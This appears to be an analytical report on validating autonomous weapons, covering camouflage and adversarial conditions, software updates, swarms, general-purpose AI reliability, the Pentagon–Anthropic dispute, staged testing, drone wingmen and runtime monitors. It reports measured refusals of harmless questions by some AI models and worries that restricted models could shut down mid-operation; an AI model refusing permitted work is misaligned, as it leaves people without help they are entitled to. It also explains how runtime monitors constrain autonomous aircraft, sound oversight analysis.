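Sound sensors have related difficulties. *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (2026) examines how recordings differ between microphones and seasons. Recordings from a second microphone formed their own cluster inside the network. The drone sounds showed little sign of changing with the season, but the background noise did. The researchers did not expect the remaining differences to hurt performance much in their setting, so a change of conditions isn't always serious, but testers have to measure its effect to know.

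Enemies deliberately change how their vehicles look by camouflaging them. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none camouflaged. It scored 86.6 out of 100 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on 303 photographs of camouflaged ones. The score combines how well the detector locates objects and how well it names them, so it is not the percentage of vehicles recognised. Most of the photographs were close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle was still plainly visible. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart.

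The researchers then had an image-editing model add camouflage to copies of the training photographs. With a quarter of the training data edited this way, the score on real camouflage rose to 69.9, recovering a bit under half of the loss. Adding plain black bars across the vehicles instead, which look nothing like camouflage, raised the score to 62.6.

Data from the place of use also help. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) adapted detectors of vehicles in aerial images to new regions, using incomplete labels that take little work to produce. Scores were 4 to 23 percent better than with training on the original region alone. But someone must first collect images in the new region, which may be hard if the enemy holds it.

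Shaya recommends that testers report results with the object hidden and with the background hidden, alongside the ordinary score. The air base could do this with its own footage. If engineers erase the drones and the classifier still reports drones over the eastern fence, it has learned to associate that background with drones. Testers should also report results separately for each combination of place, light and viewing angle, and officials should approve the turret only for the combinations tested.

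### An enemy who chooses the conditions

Winter comes whether or not the turret is bad at snow. An enemy who learns that the turret is bad at something will do more of it. A buyer can use an average score when nature picks the conditions, but has to look at the worst score when an opponent does. Results from Stein and colleagues for three kinds of camouflage show how this can change the choice of software. (Multi-spectral camouflage is a covering meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor.)

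| Training photographs | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 | 54.1 |
| A quarter edited to add camouflage | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 | 70.9 |
| Half edited, by a model tuned on real camouflage | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 62.9 |

The tuned model was the best detector against multi-spectral camouflage, but an enemy who knew this would use branches instead. The last column is a cautious guide, not a forecast, because scores vary by a few points between training runs and an enemy may not know the detector's weaknesses or have the right camouflage available.

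Jamming makes the software decide with less information. If the turret normally combines radar, camera and transponder signals, a test with all three working is weak evidence of how it will perform on a night when it has only the camera. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar recognition, lists stable performance under jamming among the requirements for such systems. Decoys work because a classifier responds to appearance, and they can use up ammunition or draw fire towards the wrong place. Attackers can also exploit safety rules. If the turret holds fire whenever it receives a friendly signal, an attacker has a reason to imitate one, and tightening the rule to stop imitators may endanger real friendly aircraft.

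Trials cannot establish what an enemy will do after they end, and the closest remedy is to include an opposing team in them. The team should observe how the turret behaves, change its tactics between runs, and report the turret's worst result and how much effort it took to produce. Liang reports that the Senate committee's bill would require the operational test office to ensure that autonomous weapons work "against adaptive adversaries". The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Approvals based on such tests should also have an expiry date, because opponents keep learning.

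### Updates that undo earlier results

The usual response to an enemy who adapts is to update the software. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, writes of "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt" in an AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. The strategy calls for vendors' newest AI models to be ready for use within 30 days of public release, and for systems whose components contractors can replace at commercial speed.

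Each update weakens the evidence from earlier tests. All of a network's answers depend on the same internal numbers, so retraining that corrects one weakness can change its answers on other inputs. When Liezenga and colleagues retrained their best detector on drone photographs of Chinese cities, its score rose from 18.7 to 25.8 percent on images taken from the air but fell from 29.7 to 21.9 percent on images taken from the ground.

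An update that covers only some classes is especially risky. Shaya added training images from a new viewing angle for most vehicle types and left a few types out. At a gap of 45 degrees, the network recognised the omitted types 9.0 percent of the time, compared with 22.4 percent when no type had images from the new angle. It mostly misclassified them as types that did have those images. Suppose the turret's maker adds thousands of night images of hostile drones but none of gliders. The update could make the turret more likely to shoot at a glider, and a test that counts only the drones it hits would show an improvement.

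Testers can seldom repeat the full test every time the software changes. If the turret's software changed every 30 days, testers flying 20 passes a day would complete 600 passes on each version, which could only rule out error rates above about 0.5 percent.

Engineers can check an update by running the old and new versions on the same recorded encounters and looking at every case where the decision changed. If an update changes 12 decisions in 100,000 recordings (invented figures), people can examine all 12 in an afternoon. The method works best for the classifier alone, because a new version that points the camera differently would have recorded different images. Testers also have to regularly replace the recordings they hide from the developer, because a developer who learns after every update whether it passed will gradually fit the software to those recordings. Keeping the runtime monitor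 unchanged also helps, because the evidence for it still applies after the classifier is updated, as long as the two still communicate in the same way.

### Groups of machines

Even thorough tests of single machines don't cover how several of them behave together. Anduril, quoted in Just Security, says its Altius drones can coordinate their hunting as a team under one operator. Suppose two turrets share their tracks. The first classifies a glider as a possible drone and sends this to the second. The second has inconclusive sensor data, treats the message as independent evidence and reports a drone. The first then treats that report as confirmation and fires. Both turrets followed their specifications and might have passed tests individually.

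Shared software also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose 300 drones each inspect a different truck in a civilian convoy, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking. If their errors are independent, there is a 3 percent chance that at least one drone attacks, and it will almost always be only one. If they all run the same software and the trucks look alike, the errors may coincide. In the extreme case, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all 300 attack. The expected number of wrongful attacks is the same in both cases, and testers cannot tell the cases apart by testing single drones.

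Published error rates for groups of armed machines are hard to find. The example of a swarm that arrives after its target formation has scattered is hypothetical, and nobody has reported how often real software would attack the wrong tank. Testers cannot test every interaction, because 300 drones form 44,850 pairs, and larger groups add more combinations.

A programme can test a group of drones as one weapon, at the size it plans to field, while testers cut links, remove drones and feed false tracks to one of them. It can then limit the approval to that size. Giving each drone a monitor that works without messages from the others would also stop one drone's error from spreading unchecked, though it would not help if every monitor missed the same errors. Swarm Forge, a project in the Pentagon's January strategy, pairs elite units with technology companies to find, test and scale new ways of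 fighting with AI. The strategy requires measures of deployment speed and cycle time for such projects, but its public text includes no measure of wrongful engagements.

### General-purpose models

Models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT learn from very broad collections of text and images and answer questions put in ordinary language. They can analyse large amounts of data and help troops identify likely targets, as they have in the war in Iran, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. They are harder to validate than a detector that chooses among 15 vehicle types, because they can give almost any answer and may answer the same question differently the next time. NOTUS also notes that Directive 3000.09 contains no specific protocols for testing AI.

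In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured that inconsistency by asking 18 models 544 elementary questions, six times each. The questions were arranged in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, their average success rate was 86 percent. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92 percent.

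About 73 percent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. Partly hidden objects were a recurring cause. More reasoning did little to help. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, it improved from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and algorithmic groups, but only from 67 to 70 percent on visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found weak vision on tasks that people can solve. The best of eight models solved 65.6 percent with three tries per question.

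These figures are weak evidence of a purpose-built target recogniser's error rate. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had failed, so the questions are harder for models than a random sample of images would be. A purpose-built detector also normally gives the same answer each time it is shown the same image, whereas these models' answers varied between tries. The models' weakness with partly hidden objects does resemble the camouflage results. Testers of the turret could also use this method by slightly altering a recorded helicopter's position or lighting and counting how often the turret gets every variant right.

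The study is more directly relevant to anyone who would put a general-purpose model in charge of a weapon. GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate on a single try was 2.2 percent, which is 220 times the turret's limit of 1 in 10,000. The study deliberately used difficult questions, which explains some of the gap, but a developer would have to show that this explains nearly all of it. Using a second model as a check may help less than expected. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, even though they came from three different companies.

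### The dispute over Anthropic's models

The Pentagon's January strategy ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services within 180 days. It also told the department to use models free of company rules that might limit lawful military applications. The main reason it gives is competition with other countries. The Department of War writes that in this race "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.)

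Anthropic, whose Claude models were already running on classified networks, would not give up two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February its chief executive explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), writing that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He defined these as weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets. He thought they "may prove critical for our national defense", but argued that without proper oversight they could not be relied on to show the judgment of trained troops, and that they needed "proper guardrails, which don't exist today". He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability research, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

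Amodei's reliability argument is plausible given the evidence on vision and consistency, but he gave no error rate and no threshold at which Anthropic would change its mind. The reliability of AI models is also changing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered correctly all 16 times on 50 percent of the groups in *Humanity's First Exam*, and Fable 5.2 did so on 74 percent. The company still held in September that AI was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

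Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. So the disagreement was largely about who sets the limits. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, accused Amodei of wanting personal control of the military, Fortune (2026) reported. An unnamed official later told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been "in the loop", but the directive does not require this.

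Hegseth also argued that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation. There is some evidence for the related worry that a model might refuse harmless requests. *Humanity's First Exam* reports refusals on its harmless questions only from Anthropic's models, on 1.6 percent of tries for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.6 percent for Fable 5.2. A commander under attack could not accept such refusals from a weapon. However, they come from the models and their filters, so deleting a restriction from a contract would not remove them. The Pentagon would have to test for unexpected refusals whatever the contract allowed.

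Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March under two laws, and Anthropic sued. In August a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record as "slim". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, and accepted that Hegseth's concern about shutdowns was reasonable. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) reports that Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October. Both rulings concern the government's powers and motives, and neither court measured how reliably a model can choose targets.

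### What testers can validate well

Some recognition tasks avoid most of these difficulties because engineers can define the target by a physical property, which testers can vary across the whole operating envelope. The Phalanx can distinguish the missiles it shoots at from most harmless objects by their speed. The Harpy homes in on radar transmissions, which a receiver can measure and testers can reproduce on a range, although the measurement doesn't reveal who is standing next to the radar.

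Image recognition does better when the task is narrow. Shaya's 98.5 percent score on vehicles with most of their surroundings hidden came from a test on ten known types, in similar terrain and at an angle within two degrees of the training images. Liezenga and colleagues tried off-the-shelf detectors, which did best on people who filled a large part of the image. That was the only task on which any of them passed 60 percent on the researchers' stricter score, and none passed 10 percent on small objects seen from the air. A turret that waits until an object looks large in its camera image will therefore classify it more reliably, but will have less time to shoot.

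A base can also make the task easier by changing its surroundings. If it closed its airspace during an alert and 2 harmless objects a day came within range instead of 40, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean one wrongful engagement every 500 days. That is half as often as a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce with normal traffic. Testers could demonstrate the 1 in 1,000 rate with about 3,000 clean passes instead of 30,000. The remaining objects would be unusual, such as a glider whose pilot missed the warning or a damaged helicopter with a dead transponder, and the 3,000 passes would have to consist of cases like these.

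## Testing in stages, from simulation to live fire

It would be too dangerous to fly a damaged helicopter with a dead transponder past a loaded gun turret to see whether it fires. Testers instead start by running the turret's real software with a simulated helicopter and gun, then replace the simulated parts with real ones a few at a time. First they feed artificial signals to the real electronics. Then they connect the real sensors but leave the gun empty, and after that they add dummy weapons. Next they conduct live fire on a range, and finally ordinary troops use the weapon against an opposing team. Each test encounter generally costs more than at the previous stage, so finding faults early saves money.

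### What each stage can find

A simulator computes what the radar and camera would receive and passes it to the software. Simulation is a good way to find mistakes in the software's logic. If the turret fires into a sector the operator has closed, engineers can replay the same second until they know why. They can also try encounters that are too rare or dangerous to stage. But the simulator contains only what its programmers thought to include. For example, if the turret shoots at gulls and nobody modelled gulls, the simulation will not reveal the problem, however many times it is run.

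In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers wire the turret's own computer to equipment that imitates the radar and camera. The test runs in real time, so it exposes delays that may not appear in a simulation on an office computer. For example, the processor might fall behind when 30 drones appear at once, leaving the operator's stop command in a queue behind old camera frames. The artificial signals bypass the real sensors, so this stage doesn't test how well those sensors detect drones.

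Next the turret stands beside a real runway with an empty gun and logs what it would have shot. This tests the turret against real glare, rain and birds without endangering friendly aircraft that pass. It doesn't test how well the turret works when firing shakes its camera.

Engineers use dummy weapons to test the connection between the software and the weapon. They can put an inert missile on an aircraft to see how the aircraft handles the weight and whether launch commands reach the missile. They can also use dummy rounds to test a turret's feed and firing circuit.

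With live ammunition, recoil and smoke disturb the camera, and falling debris from one drone may look like another drone. Testers can fire only so many shots, and for safety they clear the range of the people and aircraft that the turret most needs to avoid. (The Pentagon also uses "live-fire testing" in a special sense. GAO defines it as realistic testing of the survivability and lethality of systems configured for combat.)

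Trials with ordinary troops reveal mistakes that engineers would not make. A tired crew may leave the turret in automatic mode after an alert ends, or ignore a warning that sounds 50 times a night. A team playing the enemy can look for ways to trick the system, but it still has to guess what a real enemy would do.

The paces in this table are invented.

| Stage | Turret encounters | Main expense | Result that should stop progress |
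|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 100,000 a night | Building and checking the models | A repeatable shot at a harmless object inside the operating envelope |
| Real electronics, artificial signals | 1,440 a day | A laboratory and a full set of electronics | A late stop command, or a different decision from the simulation on the same input |
| Real sensors, empty gun | 20 a day | Aircraft, crews and airspace | A logged decision to fire at a friendly aircraft |
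| Dummy weapons | 20 a day | The same, plus instrumented weapons | A firing signal while the operator has the gun on hold |
| Live fire | 10 a day | Ammunition, target drones and a cleared range | A round outside the permitted arc |
| Ordinary troops against an opposing team | 50 a week | A unit, an opposing team and weeks of range time | A wrongful engagement, or a cheap trick that reliably beats the turret |

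At these rates, 30,000 encounters would take one night in simulation, three weeks in the laboratory, four years with an empty gun, eight years with a loaded one, and more than eleven years in exercises with troops. Anyone who claims a wrongful engagement rate of 1 in 10,000 is therefore relying mostly on simulated encounters, so the claim depends on the quality of the simulator.

### Checking the simulator

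Engineers can check a simulator by comparing its predictions with real flights. Before a day on the range, they freeze the turret's software and the simulator, simulate the planned flights and record the results, such as the distance at which the turret first detects a quadcopter, how steadily it tracks the quadcopter, and how often the classifier mistakes a glider for a drone. Then they fly the real flights and measure how much the results differ from the predictions.

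Suppose the simulator predicts that the classifier will misclassify 20 of 100 gliders at dusk (the figures in this example are invented). Even if the prediction is right, chance will usually put the real count between 12 and 28. A count of 21 would therefore be reassuring, but a count of 45 would mean that the simulator is wrong about dusk. The safety case could then no longer use simulated results for dusk, though it could still use those for conditions where the gap between the predicted and real counts was small.

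The engineers will want to adjust the simulator until it also gives 45. That is sensible, but the 45 gliders have then been used to adjust the simulator, so they cannot also be used to test it. Testing the adjusted version requires a new forecast and new flights.

Rare errors are harder to check. If the simulator forecasts one wrongful shot in 10,000 passes, 300 clean passes on the range do little to confirm it, because a turret with ten times that error rate would usually have 300 clean passes too. Testers can learn more from each flight by comparing simulator and range results for measures that vary on every pass, such as detection distance and the classifier's scores, and by flying the cases that the turret often gets wrong. Close agreement on these makes the forecast for rare errors more believable but doesn't prove it.

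A simulator whose sensor images are too clean can hide rare errors completely. For example, a turret might fire when its classifier gives an object a hostile score above 0.9. In crisp simulated images, a distant helicopter scores between 0.1 and 0.3, so a million runs produce no wrongful shots. On the real turret, vibration and dust degrade the camera's images. The helicopter's average score is still about 0.2, but an occasional blurred frame scores 0.95 and the turret fires. Comparing average scores would miss this, so engineers have to compare the full distribution of simulated and real scores. They can also add blur and noise measured from the real camera to the simulated images.

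The Army's test command builds digital models of its vehicle ranges. Its officials told GAO that they can run far more iterations in simulation than on a physical range, and can simulate weather that does not occur on the day of a test. This is very useful, but results for weather the range has not had need care, because nobody has measured the simulator's error in those conditions.

### The X-62A

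The X-62A is an experimental aircraft that was originally a two-seat F-16D, according to TWZ. It has been through much of this sequence with software that learned to fly by trial and error. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began in simulation with the AlphaDogfight Trials. It invited eight companies to enter dogfighting programs in a series of knockout tournaments, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024). *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one entry and the simulator, which modelled how an F-16 flies. The practice opponents ranged from programs that behaved like cruise missiles to expert fighter pilots. DARPA chose dogfighting because human pilots also must master its basic manoeuvres before attempting harder missions.

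*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how teams then moved from software simulation to hardware-in-the-loop tests and finally to flight. The learned software flew the X-62A against simulated opponents and later, in 2023, against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over.

These flights were good evidence that software trained in a simulator could handle a real jet near another one, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform in combat. According to the same paper, the X-62A's setup as of 2025 did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents.

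The Air Force Test Pilot School added a real sensor in April 2026, in a programme called HAVE HEAT. Kohler, of the 412th Test Wing's public affairs office, writes that the software used live infrared data to direct the aircraft to intercept an airborne target, a T-38 jet trainer. Lockheed Martin (2026), which makes the infrared pod, reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. The real sensor made the task harder because passive infrared measures direction well but distance poorly, whereas a simulator can give the software exact values for both.

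In an intercept, the aircraft moves into position to attack but does not fire. The sample of 27 is also small, and even if the software had succeeded every time, its true failure rate could be as high as 10.5 percent. At the same pace, 300 intercepts would take about 89 flights.

AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* describes a parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, which evaluated safety rules meant to stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its operator. Such rules serve a similar purpose to a runtime monitor, and they matter more in an aircraft with no seat for a safety pilot.

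### The drone wingmen

The Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft have no such seat. The first batch comes in two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, which first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A, which followed in October. (The Y marks a prototype, and the production versions drop it.)

General Atomics had people fly its aircraft by remote control at first. *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy* (Losey, 2025) reports that Anduril planned to make its aircraft semi-autonomous from the first takeoff, which the company said would let it "leapfrog" parts of the testing process. "There is no stick and throttle," said Diem Salmon, an Anduril vice president. "Semi-autonomous" here refers to flying the aircraft, not to choosing targets. Salmon was describing a preplanned flight that begins at the push of a button, with people on the ground overseeing it.

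The claim has some merit. A company that starts with remote control has to test the aircraft again when software takes over. General Atomics responds that remote piloting collects better performance data and reduces risk, and problems with a new airframe are easier to diagnose when the autonomy software isn't also new. Anduril fired its first missile more than four months before General Atomics, despite having flown two months later. But this compares only two aircraft, one of which was grounded for six weeks. By skipping remote piloting, Anduril also skipped a stage of flight testing, and autonomous taxiing and takeoff are not evidence of how a drone will handle a missile.

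The grounding followed the crash of a YFQ-42A shortly after takeoff on 6 April 2026. Nobody was injured, but the aircraft was a total loss, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

General Atomics' president, David Alexander, said in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026) that the company's standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties, on drones that do not manoeuvre hard. The new autopilot, designed for fighter-style turns, had flown "like 43". One crash in 43 flights is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 11 percent per flight. The older autopilot's excellent record does little to lower that figure, because the new autopilot does a different job.

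YFQ-42A test flights stopped, as they should have, after a software error caused the loss of an aircraft. They resumed on 21 May, after a safety review and a software fix. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter programmes, said the response supported the service's approach "to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. It is better to learn about an autopilot from a crash in the California desert than in a war, and the argument holds as long as the remaining tests are also done before the aircraft is used in combat.

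#### Production before the first missile

On 17 June 2026, less than a month after the YFQ-42A returned to flight, the Air Force gave both companies contracts for final development and production, four months ahead of schedule. The Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* says the designs "meet rigorous mission requirements and are ready for full-scale manufacturing", and gives a goal of more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*, describes the programme as still "deep in the developmental phase" at the time. Helfrich told reporters that the April crash was not a factor in the decision to buy both designs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

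By then one prototype had been flying for ten months and the other for eight. Army Recognition (2026) reported in February that the YFQ-44A had carried an inert AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, on flights that checked airworthiness, structural loads and compatibility with the missile. An Air Force experimental unit had also used the YFQ-44A in an exercise to try out ways of deploying it. Neither design had fired a missile. A month later the YFQ-42A had still not appeared in public with any weapon, even an inert one, according to *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026).

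The Air Force had not chosen the software for flying missions either. It buys this "mission autonomy" separately, from a pool of six companies. Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI won funding for the first of two six-month rounds, and the Air Force plans to pick a main supplier by summer 2027, about a year after it ordered the aircraft. Helfrich said the winner would need to meet the standard for initial operational use by the end of the second round.

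A government-owned software architecture is meant to let any company's program run on either aircraft. This should keep prices down and make a poor supplier easier to replace. It also requires more testing, because two aircraft and three programs make six combinations, and a good result for one is only partial evidence for the others. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software suits its users and performs in combat. Its announcement does not list wrongful engagements among the things that would reduce the fee.

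#### What the missile shots tested

The YFQ-44A fired its first AIM-120 in July, over the Mojave Desert. According to Anduril, the aircraft's software received a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage, and it fired. The target was "digital", existing only as data. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says that earlier flights had checked the aircraft's handling with an inert missile and then the data link between the two. This is the standard order for such tests, and General Dale White said that the shot allowed the programme to check its digital models against real data. The announcement doesn't include the models' predictions or how far they differed from the results, so an outsider can't judge how good the models are.

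White also called the tests "operational validation", although the same announcement describes them as developmental testing. The team that ran the shot included contractors as well as military and civilian government staff. That is normal at this stage, but very different from having ordinary pilots use the aircraft against people trying to defeat it.

The YFQ-42A fired its first missile in November, also at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). The Air Force was already looking to buy at least 500 of these first-generation aircraft by 2032 (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). The YFQ-42A had begun flying with crewed fighters in September, with the actual teaming trials still to come (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*).

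The Air Force says that a human operator will always decide whether to release a weapon, which would make these aircraft semi-autonomous weapons. The missile shots are reasonable evidence that the aircraft can carry out an order to fire. They would be very little evidence that a later version could pick its own targets, because in July the aircraft got the target's position from a track and a person decided to fire.

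So far, ordering early is mainly a financial risk. Anduril says its first production aircraft will support further testing before the Air Force fields them, so a fault found in 2027 may require expensive changes to finished aircraft without having endangered anyone. Early orders could become a safety risk later, because an official with 150 aircraft on order and a public fielding date has a strong reason to decide that a bad test result is tolerable.

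### Bringing testers in earlier

GAO says American weapons programmes have long had this problem. They start with optimistic assumptions about a weapon's performance, and the problems emerge in testing late in development. Traditionally, the military completes the first operational tests with weapons from an initial production run. GAO calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" because it reveals trouble that began much earlier. The Navy and the Pentagon complained that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays. GAO replied that it had not meant to, and clarified that delays have several causes, including technical problems that surface late.

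In June 2025, the expected time to deliver a first usable capability averaged about 12 years across 79 major programmes, up from 10 years across 82 programmes in 2019. To shorten this time, GAO proposes copying companies that develop complicated products quickly. These companies test in short cycles, get feedback from users throughout, and use digital twins, computer models of a particular product that engineers update with data from the real one.

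GAO auditors examined eight weapons programmes. Officials from nearly half said they had not asked testers for input when they wrote the acquisition strategy, the plan that sets out what the contract will require. GAO found no consideration of using digital twins to support testing in cycles in any of the strategies and test plans that it reviewed. Pentagon policy requires cyclical test plans for software programmes, but not for the major weapons route or the middle tier of acquisition, a route for rapid prototyping and fielding that skips some of the usual steps. Those two routes account for most of the spending on weapons.

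Missing the contract stage can delay access to models and data. Air Force testers told GAO that getting them from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. During such a delay, the government could not make its own forecasts for the turret before range days, so it could not check the contractor's simulator. Navy testers said that programme managers have little incentive to involve them early, and that many put off testing while they deal with other problems.

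GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with seven and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, which would have required agreements with users on how they give feedback throughout testing. It thought its existing policy covered this.

GAO makes a persuasive case for early involvement, and the year lost to negotiation is hard to defend. Short cycles need more care with an autonomous weapon than with most products, because every change to the software weakens the evidence from earlier trials. A programme can use the cycles to find and fix faults, then freeze one version and use trials of that version as evidence. The companies GAO studied also begin with a "minimum viable product", the simplest version worth having. For the air base, this could be a turret that finds and tracks drones but leaves firing to a person. Troops would get something useful while engineers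 kept testing the automatic mode with the trigger disconnected.

### Ranges, jamming and targets

Frequent testing requires infrastructure, and every Pentagon and service test organisation whose plans GAO reviewed wants more investment in it. But testers depend mostly on the weapons programmes for money, and Air Force and Navy officials said that programmes with small budgets struggle to pay for digital tools or other infrastructure. A central office, the Test Resource Management Center, funds projects too big for one service, but only if they meet the needs of several. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, recommended giving test sites a higher priority in military construction.

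Testers can extend what a test range can do by mixing real and simulated forces. The Army's test command has run an event with live and virtual equipment at sites across the country. A virtual aircraft can help test how an operator copes with a crowded sky, but not whether the turret's camera would recognise that aircraft.

Jamming is difficult to test outdoors because the signals travel beyond the test range. A transmitter strong enough to disrupt satellite navigation across a test area can also affect airliners, so American testers have to coordinate with the civil aviation and radio authorities, and usually work in remote areas at limited hours. The turret's operating envelope includes jamming by day and night and in almost any weather, which a few permitted nights will not cover. Engineers can jam freely inside a shielded chamber or through a cable to the receiver, but neither setup combines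 a moving drone, a confused operator and a jammer.

Realistic targets are scarce too. A digital target costs little and cannot fall on anyone, but it has no radar echo, so the missile's seeker has nothing to detect. Two foreign programmes have gone further than the American one in testing against physical targets. In December 2025, a Turkish Kizilelma drone fired a missile at a target drone, and an Australian MQ-28 hit a jet-powered one with an AIM-120, according to Trevithick's article on the July shot.

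Testers can easily supply small hostile drones for the air base's turret, but harmless aircraft are harder to test with. Testers can fly a real helicopter past an empty gun, or a remotely piloted stand-in past a loaded one. They cannot responsibly fly the real helicopter past a loaded gun, so someone has to argue that the software behaves the same way in both tests.

The Pentagon is already testing a real turret of this kind, called Edda. Shephard's *US military tests AI-powered CUAS turret against drone swarms* describes it as portable, autonomous and designed to destroy drones. Its suppliers say an engagement can cost as little as $7 per target. The chief executive of 9 Mothers, one of the suppliers, said in September 2026 that it had completed "a large number" of tests but that he could not disclose further details. A base commander would want to know how many of those tests had a friendly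 aircraft in view and whether the gun was loaded with live ammunition.

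## Building and testing the means to supervise and stop a weapon

A base commander would also want to know how the crew stops the turret and how long that takes. Engineers build controllability out of particular parts, such as a limit on where the gun can point or a button that cuts its firing circuit, and testers can measure how often and how fast each part works. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon has to complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The U.S. Department of Defense also requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off. As with acceptable risk, the directive leaves the figures to each programme. (All the numbers below about the turret and a loitering munition are invented.)

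### Limits on area, time and targets

The simplest controls are the ones a commander sets before launch. If civilian traffic is evenly spread, confining a loitering munition to 10 square kilometres instead of 20 roughly halves the number of civilian vehicles it will meet. A time limit keeps the munition from acting on outdated information about the area. A lorry travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 13 kilometres in 20 minutes, so a road that was empty at launch may be busy when the munition arrives.

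An area limit works only if the weapon can locate itself accurately. An enemy who feeds a munition false satellite signals could shift its permitted area onto a village. Designers therefore need a second source of position data, such as an inertial sensor, and a rule for what the munition does when the two sources give different positions. The turret avoids this problem because it stays in one place and a sensor on its mount measures where the barrel points.

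A target list restricts the weapon to certain types of object, but it works only if the classifier identifies each object correctly. Even if helicopters are left off the turret's list, the turret could still fire on a helicopter that the software has mistaken for a drone.

### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor enforces limits while the weapon operates. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor they flew on the X-62A, an experimental F-16, to keep the aircraft within limits on area, height and g-force.

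Their monitor reads the aircraft's position, speed, height and attitude. From that starting point it repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn of 180 degrees, and finds the smallest margin to any limit along the simulated path. If h(x) is the margin when the aircraft is in state x, and φ(t, x) is its state after t seconds of the backup manoeuvre, the monitor calculates

the minimum of h(φ(t, x)) for t between 0 and T.

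It also checks that the turn is complete by time T. A positive result means the aircraft can still avoid crossing the line. This is much more useful than checking whether the aircraft has already crossed it, because a fast jet can be inside the permitted area and already unable to stay there.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an arrangement many systems use, in which a monitor watches an unverified controller and a switch hands control to a simpler backup all at once. In the automatic system that keeps fighters from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed roll and pull-up. Another kind of monitor passes the pilot's commands through unchanged while the safety margin is large, then blends in more of the backup manoeuvre as the margin shrinks.

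In September 2024, the X-62A flew 14 test points in which a pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, pushing against a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet and rolling towards forbidden airspace. The aircraft stayed inside the height and area limits every time. It exceeded the g-limits by fractions of a g, because the researchers had only capped the command, and the real controls overshot in a way that their simplified model left out. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the height limits, and the monitor began intervening rather far from the floor.

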